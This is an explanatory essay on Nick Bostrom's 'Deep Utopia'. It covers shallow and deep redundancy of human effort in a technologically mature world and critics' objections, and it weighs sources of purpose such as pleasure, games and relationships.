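# Shallow and Deep Redundancy: Nick Bostrom on Human Purpose After Technological Maturity

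## The solved world and the end of paid work

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people would do, and why they would bother, if technology had solved every practical problem. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) was about how things could go wrong once machines became more capable than people. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes that things go well, which creates a different problem because much of what people do all day is worth doing only while somebody has to do it.

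Shallow redundancy is the condition in which the economy no longer needs human labour. Deep redundancy is the wider condition in which almost no practical goal requires human effort, at work or outside it.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is written as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, with a chapter for each day. Three friends attend and discuss the lectures afterwards at the public baths. The book also includes handouts, set readings (one about a fox, another about a space heater that benefits from a billionaire's will), a blackout, and a dean who cuts a lecture short. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, warns readers that Bostrom tries out ideas, follows tangents and hedges on several of the main questions. Bostrom himself said in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024) that the book does not state a thesis and then argue for it, and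 that he wanted to put readers in a position to think the questions through for themselves. The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) quotes him describing his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed". So Bostrom does not always hold the positions he lays out in the book.

If AI goes well, some group of people, perhaps in a company or a government, may have to decide what sort of future to aim for. Bostrom would like them to have his work to read first.

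Bostrom sets aside three problems to reach his question. The first is alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The second is governance, which includes stopping people from using obedient AI systems for war or oppression. The third is the ethics of digital minds, which means working out which artificial minds have interests that count morally and treating them accordingly. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that most effort should go into these problems, since whether anyone reaches utopia depends on them. He sets them aside because somebody, at some point, should also ask what comes after. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a review on a personal blog, complains that this leaves out class, and asks whose utopia it would be. That would be a serious criticism of a forecast, but Bostrom's question is conditional, and it can be a good question even if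 the condition is never met.

### Technological maturity and the ladder of utopias

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. *New Book Summary*, a digest of the book, describes it as close to the maximum possible control over nature. A solved world is a technologically mature world whose people have also dealt with its practical problems. Maturity does not guarantee this, since a civilisation could have enormous powers and use them horribly. Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia* suggests Bostrom may be too optimistic in positing that a society with the greatest possible technological powers would also be a very good one.

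Some things would remain scarce in a solved world. Two billionaires cannot both own the largest yacht on Earth, however rich they become. Land stays finite too, and The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* points out that housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries. A solved world does not strictly depend on AI. Bostrom thinks programmers with unlimited time could write a separate program for each task in the economy, but he expects AI to be the actual route because building one system that can learn all of the tasks is far easier.

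Calum Chace, a reviewer of the book, finds the assumption implausible. Every solved problem so far has exposed new ones, and Chace expects that to continue, with life getting a little better each day but never reaching a final state. He may well be right about science. His objection weakens the argument about jobs less, because that argument assumes only that machines will become better than people at the available work, including solving any new problems.

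Bostrom sorts utopias by how much they change. Smith lists five kinds in ascending order:

1. A governance and culture utopia has better laws and customs, on whatever model its designers favour. Feminist and Marxist utopias both belong here.
2. A post-scarcity utopia adds abundant resources, although people still have to work to put them to use.
3. A post-work utopia removes that remaining toil. Nobody has to sell their labour.
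4. A post-instrumental utopia extends the change from jobs to the rest of life. An instrumental activity is one that a person does for a result beyond the doing of it, as when someone brushes their teeth to keep them healthy. Here people get such results without the effort.
5. A plastic utopia adds the power to reshape people themselves, including their bodies, their moods and what they enjoy.

Most utopian writing stays near the bottom of this ladder. Its societies still have problems, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* puts it, and people just handle them better. Folk tales went somewhat higher. Bostrom mentions the Land of Cockaigne, the medieval peasant's dream of endless food and rest, and observes that anybody with a full fridge and a free weekend already has a fair part of it without feeling especially utopian. Sources use the terms differently. The Economist uses "post-scarcity"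 for a world where AI does all economically valuable work, which is post-work on Smith's list. Shallow redundancy comes with the third rung and deep redundancy with the fourth.

### Why demand for human labour would disappear

The argument for shallow redundancy, roughly as Bostrom gave it to Clearer Thinking, has four steps.

1. Machines come to do nearly every job better, faster and more cheaply than people.
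2. Employers and customers buy from whoever offers the better and cheaper product, so they buy what machines make.
3. People may go on wanting more goods without limit, but machines supply the additional goods as well.
4. Demand for human labour therefore falls to somewhere near zero.

Bostrom expects that people working with machines will outperform machines alone only for a time, across the economy, including in creative work. In *Philosophy and AI*, a podcast interview on The Jeff Bullas Show, he gives chess as the precedent. For about ten years after computers overtook the best human players, by his estimate, a grandmaster and a computer together could beat any computer playing alone. Then computers improved until the grandmaster's help no longer made a difference.

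The third step separates this argument from older fears about automation. Economists have usually answered those fears by saying that human wants are unlimited, so there will always be work for people to do. Bostrom can accept that wants are unlimited, because new wants need not create work for humans. A billionaire whose rival has launched a longer yacht will want an even longer one, but that is no reason to hire human shipwrights.

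A more technical reply appeals to comparative advantage. Even a party who is worse at everything can find something worth selling, as long as the better party's time is scarce, but this does not guarantee a living. Suppose a machine costs a dollar an hour to run and does ten hours of a person's work in that time. Nobody who can rent the machine will pay the person more than ten cents an hour for the same output. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which the robot costs less than the worker's food.

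Before that limit, the effects are much harder to predict. Bayesian Investor reports Bostrom's view that automating most, but not all, human labour could raise or lower wages. While part of a job still requires a person, cheap machines may make that part more valuable. Mass unemployment could then arrive long after machines have taken over most of the tasks people do today.

The evidence from late 2026 fits a middle stage of this kind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and estimated that public AI models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Yet HRD America (December 2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that US unemployment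 was 4.0% in November 2026. Machines can now do some kinds of work that take people many hours, mostly in software, but paid work as a whole is nowhere near redundant.

Bostrom allows exceptions even at the end of the process. Some customers care about a product's origin as well as its qualities. They pay more for a trinket made by an indigenous craftsperson than for an identical one from a sweatshop, and they may prefer to watch human athletes even when robots run faster. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he gives priests, prostitutes and politicians as examples of workers whom people might want to be human whatever a machine could do. Calum Chace reports two narrower cases from the book, which are jobs where the customer wants a conscious practitioner and jobs that require the worker to have moral status, meaning that the worker's own interests matter morally.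 Chace adds that people would lose even these jobs if conscious machines arrived.

Conscious machines seem able to fill some of the jobs that would otherwise be left to humans, but not all of them. A conscious machine could satisfy a patient who wants to talk to a being that really feels something, and it could hold an office reserved for beings with moral status. It would not satisfy a customer who wants a bowl thrown by a human potter, because that customer is paying for a human's work. How many jobs remain for humans depends on how much people turn out to care about human origin.

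Kirkus Reviews quotes Bostrom as writing that this sort of automation would remove "both the need and the opportunity for paid work". His argument supports the claim about opportunity, but the need disappears only if people have another source of income. That depends on who owns the machines, which is part of the governance problem he has set aside. In Bayesian Investor's reading, returns on capital and land could keep everyone in luxury if things go well. The reviewer also worries that the population could grow until wealth per person is no longer utopian, and says Bostrom doesn't discuss this in enough detail to show how painful the remedy would be.

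### Keynes's forecast and positional goods

Productivity has risen enormously before, yet people still go to work. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. In Bostrom's reconstruction, Keynes projected recent growth forward, concluded that his generation's descendants would be four to eight times richer, and assumed that people that rich would hardly bother to work.

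The average working week in rich countries fell from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to under 40 now, according to The Economist. Bostrom roughly estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less than when Keynes was writing. People also spend more years in school and retirement, which a weekly average doesn't capture. But Bostrom writes that "greed has triumphed over sloth," because people took most of the productivity gains as consumption rather than leisure.

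Part of the explanation is positional goods, whose value to their owner depends on having more or better than other people. If one owner has a 200-metre yacht and a rival builds a 210-metre one, the first has to spend again to regain their position, and no amount of economic growth can give both of them the longer yacht. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1977 that such goods make up a growing share of what people want as they get richer, so more of their time and money goes into competing. People who compete in this way can keep working long hours even after their society becomes many times more productive.

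None of this counts against shallow redundancy. Keynes was guessing how much labour people would choose to sell, and he underestimated how much more they would want. Bostrom's claim is about whether anyone will buy that labour. People can keep up with their neighbours by working late only while an employer will pay for the extra hours. Once machines undercut human labour, people will still want more but will no longer be able to earn it by working longer.

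Hirsch's pattern suggests that the exceptions could be larger than they first look. If rich people spend more and more of their money on scarce things, human performance and handiwork are obvious candidates, because machines cannot make more of them. Bostrom still expects "something approximating full unemployment", though nobody knows how much paid work would remain.

### A culture of leisure

People lose more than a wage when they lose a job. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) notes that "meaning" is loosely defined in this debate but usually covers a sense of purpose, a chance of self-fulfilment and a direction in life, all of which some people get from their jobs. Bostrom agrees that the end of paid work would remove one source of purpose. He says societies would have to build a leisure culture that teaches people to live well without employment. His book lists hobbies, spirituality,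 the arts, sport, nature, games, food and conversation among the things this culture would encourage.

He made the same case in an interview with The Creative Process, a podcast. People have always had to earn a living, he said, and so they have tied their dignity to being useful. Without that need, they would have to base their dignity on what they can be and experience. Enjoyment of art, nature and company, now treated as an extra, would become central. Schools would have to change a great deal, and so would the habits and characters that a society admires.

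Bostrom's world without jobs also has precedents. Bayesian Investor picks out two that are easy to overlook, retired people and children. Neither group has jobs, and nobody regards this as a failure. In 1800 it would have been hard to imagine so many people living at leisure at both ends of life. The Economist adds aristocrats and bohemians with their arts, monastics with their inner lives, and athletes. Keynes found the conduct of the wealthy people of his own day a very depressing sign of what leisure would do to everybody else. Bostrom is less pessimistic. In a passage that Smith quotes, he says that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be much better than one of deprivation or of endless grind under a nasty boss.

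Hammerton finds this part of the book persuasive, and reports that Bostrom thinks the loss of jobs "relatively superficial" compared with what comes after it. The precedents show that people can live contentedly without paid work, but they are weaker evidence that a whole society can. Retired people mostly look back on a working life, and children prepare for one. Aristocrats had servants and a rank to keep up, and monks and nuns follow a demanding rule that they chose. All of these groups have also lived among people who worked.

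### Whether other activities can replace a lost job

Scripter (2026) develops the fullest objection to this kind of reassurance in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*. Philosophers and economists commonly argue that mass unemployment need not make lives less meaningful, because work is only one of many sources of meaning and some of the others are better. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that jobs matter so much to people now largely because that is where they spend their time. Scripter accepts that work is tied to meaning only by history and circumstance, but argues that this same history makes the tie hard to undo.

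Part of the case concerns the place of work in present-day societies. A job is how most people contribute to anything large, and it is a sign of respectability, so someone who loses one may come to feel like a failure in general. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who trace a rise in "deaths of despair" in the United States partly to the collapse of a way of life built around working-class jobs.

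On the theories Scripter favours, a life gets its meaning from commitments and projects that a person has built up over years and come to identify with. A long-haul driver whose identity is bound up with life on the road loses that when self-driving trucks take over. Volunteering may be an excellent source of meaning in general, but it may not be one for this driver, who cannot acquire a new commitment just by deciding to have it. Recovery may be possible, on Scripter's view, but it can be slow, and some people will never manage it.

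All of this concerns the transition, when many people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. Scripter says so, and concedes to Bostrom that the harms may not carry over to a world where nobody has worked for a long time. Studies of the unemployed describe people in societies that look down on them for not having jobs, so they tell us little about a society where nobody has one. The objection therefore counts against the transition to a post-work utopia rather than the utopia itself. It may extend a little further than Scripter takes it, because Bostrom's utopians live for a very long time. If the change comes within a lifetime, some of the first utopians will be people who lost their jobs during the transition, such as truck drivers.

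Agatonović (2025) makes the stronger claim that work has been a means by which people realise themselves, that meaning and value in human life are intrinsically tied to it, and that the thought experiment of a solved world leaves this out. The claim would also apply to the end state. If "work" means employment, the claim is hard to reconcile with the people who find meaning in raising children or in unpaid research. If it means skilled and sustained effort at something worthwhile, the claim is much more plausible, but shallow redundancy does not threaten such work. A cabinetmaker with no customers can still make cabinets, and Calum Chace notes that people in this condition could go on doing work they enjoy without pay. They would have a problem only if the effort itself no longer had a point.

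## Deep redundancy: when effort outside work also loses its point

The cabinetmaker who carries on without customers may be making cabinets for her own kitchen. At technological maturity, a machine could make better ones. She would still have a reason to make them herself if she wanted to do the work, but not if all she wanted was a good kitchen.

Deep redundancy extends her situation to almost everything people do, which is why Bostrom calls a world in that condition post-instrumental.

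This is a problem for the leisure culture that Bostrom offers as a replacement for paid work, because people do many leisure activities for their results. They go to the gym to get fit, take a class to learn Italian, and spend weekends painting the spare room to make it look nicer. Bostrom told The Jeff Bullas Show that conversations about automation usually stop at full unemployment, if they get that far. He goes on to consider the activities that fill people's lives and asks whether a technologically mature world would have a shortcut to the same outcomes. He thinks it would in a large majority of cases.

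We can learn little about deep redundancy from the lives of today's very rich. Bill Gates does not have to work, as Smith points out, but he still has to brush his teeth and exercise to stay fit. In a post-instrumental world, his teeth would be clean without any effort on his part.

### Practical necessity as an exoskeleton

Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft body together and gives it shape. People have to earn the rent, look after their teeth and do many other things, and he told Clearer Thinking that every human so far has lived under such constraints. He wonders what would happen to people's souls without them, and whether people would just become "contented pleasure blobs". Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes another of Bostrom's phrases for the same state, a "weightless condition".

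The image of the shell adds to the point about shortcuts, because a job or a sick relative gives someone more than a reason to do particular things. It also gets them up in the morning, puts them among other people and makes them finish what they start. Someone free of all such demands could have plenty of worthwhile things to do and still do very few of them. Contented pensioners are therefore only limited reassurance. They no longer have to work, but they still have to look after their health, their homes and often their grandchildren.

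Other people's needs give much of human effort its point. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, told Bostrom about a friend who still preferred to talk over her problems with him rather than with an AI, and said he worried that by next year she might not. Bostrom replied that if AI systems became better companions, people would lose one of the ways they are useful to each other. Deep redundancy extends this loss to other kinds of effort outside work.

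### The argument in steps

Bostrom makes his case mostly by example. A reconstruction of it as an argument has three premises:

1. People do much of their unpaid activity for a result beyond the activity itself.
2. At technological maturity, a shortcut gives the same result, or a better one, for almost no effort.
3. Where a person wants only the result, and a shortcut gives it, making the effort has no practical point.

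It follows that much of the effort people now make outside work would have no practical point.

The first premise is hard to deny, and it may cover more activities than people realise. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis reads Bostrom as finding that many activities people call intrinsically valuable have a large instrumental component, and that they lose their appeal once a person's presence no longer helps. A person can test this by imagining that the result would come about anyway and asking whether they would still want to do the activity.

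The second premise is a claim about engineering, and people who doubt the technology have reason to dispute it. The third is close to a truism, since it applies only to people who want nothing except the result. Bostrom includes the same condition when he talks about effort someone makes "only to get to a point" they could have reached by pressing a button.

Whether the argument applies depends on what result a person wants. Astral Codex Ten observes that reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter would be cheating. A climber wants to have climbed the mountain herself, which no machine can do for her, so the argument does not apply to goals like hers.

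### Exercise, learning and shopping

People who imagine life without a job often say they would spend more time working out. But Bostrom says that at technological maturity, a pill could have the same physiological effects as an hour on the cross-trainer. Hammerton reports another version from the book, in which nanobots, machines small enough to work inside the body, condition people while they sleep.

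A woman who runs five miles before breakfast may want to be fit, may enjoy the running, and may want to have earned her fitness. At present, the run gives her all three.

If a pill makes a runner fit, and she ran only for her health, she can stop running without losing anything she cared about.

A runner still has to run to feel the cold air and see the view from the top of the hill, so enjoyment remains a reason to run in a post-instrumental world. It is a weaker reason in a plastic world, where she could also alter her own mind. Bostrom's example is a strenuous climb that ends in a jolt of joy at the summit. If the climber wants only the joy, a drug or direct brain stimulation could provide it without side effects or addiction. But a runner who wants to enjoy running, rather than just to feel enjoyment, still has to run, or at least have the experience of running.

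A pill also cannot make it true that she earned her fitness. In a plastic world she could make herself feel that she had earned it, but the feeling would be false. How much the achievement impresses her may change, however. Some runners would probably find that they had cared about earning their fitness only because there was no other way to get it.

Most runners have mixed motives. If a man runs mainly for his heart and a little for pleasure, his run would still have a point in a solved world, but the pleasure alone might not be enough to get him out the door on a wet morning.

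Learning looks harder to replace. In his interview with Bi, Bostrom says that to download a skill, a machine would have to read the state of millions, billions or even trillions of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much, and physically make those changes. Bostrom calls this a task for "mature superintelligence". Until then, he says, anyone who wants fine control over what goes on in their brain should stick to reading, thinking, talking and meditating.

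Bostrom still expects installing knowledge directly in the brain to be possible at technological maturity, and according to Hammerton the book includes a five-page handout on its prospects. On The Jeff Bullas Show, he argued roughly that knowing mathematics consists in having one's synapses in a certain configuration, so anything that can produce that configuration can install mathematics. Nanobots in the cortex might do it. It would be easier still for people who had uploaded their minds to computers, because software could edit the parameters directly. This suggests that nothing in physics forbids the shortcut, but the engineering remains speculative, and a sceptic has stronger grounds for doubt here than in the other everyday cases.

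Bostrom has applied the same thinking to his own profession. In his late teens he thought that AI systems or enhanced humans would one day do philosophy far better than he could, so he decided it was more useful to work on questions where having the answer now might matter. That makes sense if the point of philosophy is to get answers. But he also suggested to Bi that people with extremely long lives might save some mysteries, like bottles of rare champagne, so they would still have something to discover in a thousand years. Those people would want to find the answers themselves, and having them installed would spoil the discovery.

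Shopping and gardening differ in a similar way. EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work* asks whether anyone would bother shopping if an algorithm could get better results. Someone who needs a winter coat would presumably be glad if the right one arrived without any effort. Calum Chace adds gardening and collecting antiques to the activities that AI would make feel pointless, but these fit less well. A collector who suddenly received every antique she was looking for would lose her hobby. Many gardeners do their own weeding even though they could already pay someone else to do it.

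### Parenting

Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom as writing that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", and that parents might then be "slightly harming" their child whenever they did some of the parenting themselves. Davis describes the substitute as an emotionally responsive AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways".

If Bostrom is right about this, it is harder to justify doing the work yourself in parenting than in exercise. A runner who ignores the pill uses only her own time. But if a father insists on teaching his daughter to read when a machine would teach her better, she learns less well so that he can keep his sense of purpose. That gives him a moral reason to stop, in addition to having no practical reason to continue.

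"Harming" may be too strong a word, though, because giving a child less than the best possible care is not usually harm. The daughter is worse off than she would be with the machine, but she could still be far better off than any child alive today. Hardly anyone would say that a mother harms her child even slightly by reading a bedtime story herself when a trained actor is available.

A more serious doubt is whether the machine could be better in every respect. Bostrom thinks relationships are one of the more plausible places for purpose to survive. He told Bi that replacing a parent with a functionally superior robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship between two people. That value might be lost even if nobody could detect the swap, because people who care about truth in their relationships would have lost something without knowing it. If part of what is good for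 a child is a relationship with this particular parent, a machine cannot provide everything that is good for the child.

That gives parents more reason to keep the relationship than to keep doing the chores. A machine could change the nappies and teach long division, which might leave the parents with something like the role of a devoted grandparent. Chace reports another problem from the book, which would affect even parents who kept a larger role. Raising children could not take up enough of a very long life to provide its purpose.

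### Whether anything would still be worth doing

It is easy to overstate deep redundancy as the claim that nothing would be worth doing. Chace writes that no task, not even a pastime, would be worthwhile for humans or post-humans. Smith asks, "Why do anything at all?" Hammerton writes more carefully that AI could do better than us at "almost anything we might consider doing", including the pursuit of personal enrichment.

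Hammerton's claim is about performance, while Chace's is about what people have reason to do. Inferring the second from the first requires assuming that only performance matters. But people sing in the car even though professionals sing better, and The Economist reports Bostrom's view that most people would go on enjoying things with intrinsic value, such as tasty food.

Bostrom's own wording is mostly closer to Hammerton's. On The Jeff Bullas Show he said that shortcuts would put "a little question mark" above many activities, which people could still do but which might seem pointless. Later in the interview he said that people in a plastic world would, at first sight, appear to have no particular reason to do any of the things open to them, but he called this the place where the book really starts. He also said that he had made some of the early material unappealing on purpose, to make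 conflicting intuitions collide. Bayesian Investor writes that automation removes, "to a first approximation", what now gives people's lives purpose, which seems about right.

### Objections to the setting

All of this supposes that people like us could end up in a solved world, and several reviewers don't believe it.

Chace doubts that problems will ever run out, but this objection weakens the argument for deep redundancy little more than it weakened the argument about jobs. He prefers the writer Kevin Kelly's idea of protopia, a very good world that keeps improving, but people there could still be deeply redundant if machines made all the improvements. To show that human effort would still have a point, Chace would need a lasting supply of problems that people solve better than machines.

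The economist Robin Hanson raises different objections on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks creatures like us are quite unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long, and he is more interested in what the far more capable creatures there would do. He also doubts that the inhabitants would have values much like Bostrom's. He complains that Bostrom says little about honour, the pleasure of hearing conquered enemies lament, or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Hanson compares Bostrom's assumption to that of people in the Soviet Union who hoped to find aliens and assumed the aliens would be communists because they would be very smart.

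Bayesian Investor also thinks Bostrom focuses too much on the values of our present culture, and expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would come to feel very differently about purpose. The reviewer adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which Bostrom mentions only briefly. People who grew up with that attitude might not mind deep redundancy much.

Davis asks why the inhabitants would still be human. Davis argues that people who could change their bodies and desires at will would want to do so, and calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe with desires left over from the African savanna. Bostrom co-founded an organisation that promotes transhumanism and is well aware of this, so Davis wonders what world Bostrom is really writing about.

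Bostrom has a reply that does not require the setting to be likely. In the opening lecture, quoted in a Kirkus Reviews profile of him, he says that deep utopia can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", where extreme conditions allow us to study "the elementary constituents of our values". In the case of the morning run, for example, fitness, enjoyment and the satisfaction of earning that fitness normally come together, so the runner does not need to know which she cares about until somebody offers her the pill. She can learn something from the offer even if it is imaginary.

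This is a good answer to Chace, and to Hanson's doubt about who would be rich and in control, because a thought experiment can isolate a value even if nobody ever lives through it. It only partly answers Davis. If the aim is to find out what present-day humans care about, humans are the right inhabitants to imagine. But in a plastic world they could also change those values, and it is unclear whether to trust their verdict from before or after the change.

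Hanson's point about values is harder to answer. The experiment can only reveal the values of the people who perform it, and a reader who prizes honour or a long line of descendants might get different results from Bostrom's. This matters because Bostrom hopes to help whoever has to choose humanity's direction, as well as to understand his own values. He could reply that the choice may fall to people alive fairly soon, who can only start from the values they have. But they would still have to decide how far to bind later generations who care about other things.

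Intuitions about such extreme cases may also be unreliable. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people's goals depend on their present situation, so a very different life can seem like somebody else's. People who have always had to pay rent may be poor judges of life without it. Hammerton complains that Bostrom makes the particle-accelerator comparison at the start but never returns to explain what his extreme cases have taught us about our values.

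## Where purpose could still come from

Bostrom answers deep redundancy by starting with an empty life and adding one kind of value at a time. He makes five additions, which he calls "five rings of defence" in a phrase that Cuthbertson quotes:

1. Pleasure.
2. Experience texture, meaning the content of an experience as distinct from how good it feels. Beauty and understanding are examples.
3. Autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake.
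4. Artificial purpose, a goal that people adopt because of the activity it makes possible, as in a game.
5. Sociocultural entanglement, meaning reasons to act that come from other people, communities and traditions.

Bostrom uses "purpose" to mean a worthwhile aim that takes a person's own sustained effort and draws on their abilities. Pleasure and experience texture don't meet this definition, since someone can have plenty of both without trying to do anything. They could make life in a solved world very good without giving it any purpose.

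### Pleasure and rich experience

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite", but that it might be the most important thing a utopia could offer. People who sneer at it tend to think of drug addicts. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander describes a much better experience, a walk in the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt on first glimpsing relativity.

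Bostrom suspects that many critics of bliss produced by technology would change their minds if they could try it. They probably would, but that would be weak evidence that they had been wrong, because the technology could also make them approve of it.

Experience texture gives the pleasure an object. A person might enjoy contemplating something beautiful, understanding a truth or admiring goodness. Bostrom points out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, the blessed contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. In a solved world people could also improve their ability to appreciate things. Alexander imagines readers with the refinement of the critic Harold Bloom, and then minds that enjoy art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. They could enjoy science in the same way, although nobody would need their help to discover it.

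Somebody who lived for a billion years might run out of art. Bostrom is unsure whether this would happen, but suggests that people could adjust what they find interesting so that they notice finer and finer differences.

Hammerton reads Bostrom as arguing that riches of this kind might compensate for what people in a solved world lack. Someone could accept this and still want a purpose.

### Activity for its own sake

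Contemplation is mostly passive, so the third defence adds activities. Alexander gives the example of a stereotypical British aristocrat, who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks the dog, plays snooker and spends the evening with a Jane Austen novel. Few people would call this life fake, even if it isn't thrilling. Its pleasures also need not fade with repetition. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom says that a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

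Like the runner who enjoys her run, the aristocrat does these things because he likes them, so a machine can't do them for him. It is less clear that they give him a purpose, since a stroll doesn't need an aim and tea takes little effort. The most absorbing activities usually need an aim, even when people do them for their own sake, and artificial purpose supplies one when it is missing. Nobody can really play chess without trying to win, for example.

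### Golf and the limits on permitted means

Bostrom's example is golf. A golfer sets herself the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes in sequence, using only what he calls an "inconvenient implement". Nobody needs the ball to be in any of the holes. She adopts the goal because golf couldn't exist without it.

The limit on the means has to be part of the goal. The golfer wants to get the ball into the hole herself, with a club, so a robot that drops it in does not achieve her goal. If she wanted only to have the ball in the hole, she could put it there by hand or ask a machine to do it, and the argument for deep redundancy would apply to her.

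People in a solved world could set themselves goals like this on any scale. Hammerton says AI could design tasks to suit people's enhanced abilities. The Economist mentions settling a new planet and trying to rebuild civilisation from scratch. It also asks how long people could be happy moving from one passion to another, as the character Peer does in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*.

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already worked out much of this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). You On AI's *The Virtual Utopia* gives the short form of his definition, that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In the full definition, a player tries to bring about some state of affairs, uses only the means the rules allow, follows rules that forbid more efficient means, and accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. In golf, the state of affairs is the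 ball being in the hole, and the rules forbid carrying it there.

Suits also imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need, and concluded that people would spend their time playing games. Some of these games would look like work. A carpenter who could have a house instantly but chooses to build one by hand is playing, because he has accepted an unnecessary obstacle. Suits was somewhat uneasy about this. Near the end of the book, his hero has a vision of people who discover that their life's work was only a game and decide that such a life is hardly worth living.

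### Danaher's utopia of games

John Danaher, who teaches law at Galway and writes mostly on the philosophy of technology, took up Suits's idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In *John Danaher on Our Coming Automated Utopia* (Carroll, 2020), he defines "work" as using skills in return for some kind of economic reward, so a game that nobody is paid to play does not count as work. According to You On AI, Danaher offers a life built around games as an alternative to idleness and to merging with machines to stay competitive.

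Games provide effort and difficulty, but not obviously a worthwhile aim. Golf is difficult, for example, but getting a ball into a hole is not worth much. This matters if, as Tasioulas (2024) suggests in *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, the core intrinsic value of work is achievement, which he defines as using human powers to meet difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end".

Bostrom's definition of purpose raises the same problem, because it also requires a worthwhile aim. He could say that the aim gets its worth from the activity it makes possible. That seems fair for an afternoon of golf, which is well spent even though its result is worthless. It is much more doubtful that this is enough for an entire life.

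Ridge (2021) says in *Games and the Good Life* that a life without play would be deeply impoverished, but finds it less plausible that games in particular are so essential. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, Knell and Rüther (2023) reject Danaher's games as a substitute for lost achievement and look instead to social work and to more passive ways of relating to valuable things. Their alternatives are close to two of Bostrom's other defences, entanglement and experience texture. Bostrom's position is therefore safer than Danaher's, because it doesn't depend on games alone.

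### Whether sport would stay interesting

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive as a source of purpose. His example is weightlifting, which he thinks is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, the few people with the best genes would compete over who could follow the plan most perfectly. An athlete who missed a session for their mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to one who hadn't missed any. Team sports would be harder to predict, but a spectator might still know before kick-off that one side had a 78.6% chance of winning.

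This would spoil a lot of sport for spectators, and it would end the hope of discovering a hidden talent. It would do less damage to taking part in sport. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win, and many could guess their finishing time to within a few minutes, but they still have to run the race.

Alexander's second objection is that if athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest competitor would get the best one and win. Enforcing a ban might require intrusive surveillance, and unfair advantage would be hard to define once parents could choose their children's genes.

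Suits's account helps here, because the rules of a game don't have to be based on anything natural. Players could agree that everyone competes in the same model of body, much as some sailing classes require identical boats. They would still have a game, though they would lose the idea of sport as a test of natural gifts and would keep arguing about the rules.

### Natural purpose and the two-person case

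Artificial purposes may feel fake because people invent them to have something to do. Bostrom thinks a solved world would also contain some natural purposes, which are reasons to act that nobody made up for that reason. He gave Clearer Thinking a deliberately simple case with two people:

1. A cares about B and wants B's preferences to be satisfied.
2. B wants A to do a certain thing personally.
3. A can therefore get what A wants only by doing it.

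If B wants A himself or herself to do something, no advance in technology gives A a shortcut, because B would not get what B wanted if a machine did it, however well. Bostrom adds that people could give their friends purposes by coming to want them to do something.

He admits that the case is a bit "hokey". Alexander, who finds it "a little gimmicky", retells it as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber somebody to save from sadness. If the person who made the pledge can't manage to be sad, they can have their brain altered so that they are.

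The pledge looks contrived, and it has another weakness in a plastic world. If technology can make the friend sad, it can also remove the sadness, so a climber who cared only about the sadness could ask for that and stay at home. The two-person case therefore works only if the climber has a reason to respect the friend's wish, rather than just to relieve the friend's disappointment.

Many ordinary wishes are like that. Greenberg, the podcast's host, gave the example of a wedding speech. If a friend has an AI write it, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is excellent, because they wanted their friend to think about them. They didn't ask in order to keep the friend busy. Cuthbertson gives the similar examples of a handmade gift that expresses a feeling for somebody and a child's drawing for a parent.

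In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) expects people to keep caring that a human wrote a philosophical work or sang a song about being in love. If he is right, audiences could give some performers a purpose that machines can't take over. He also expects fewer creators, each more important, so this purpose might reach only a few people. His main reason for predicting lives "drenched in meaning" is that humans will have to rebuild all their institutions, a job that would be finished in a solved world.

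Entanglement depends on people continuing to want things from one another, and better AI companions could weaken that desire. Bostrom wonders whether the usual distaste for such companions is just a prejudice of people who grew up without them.

### Traditions and honouring the dead

Bostrom thinks more natural versions of the two-person case are common in shared culture. A community may want to keep up a tradition that requires its members to take part. If the members built robots to perform the rituals, they would not be continuing the tradition.

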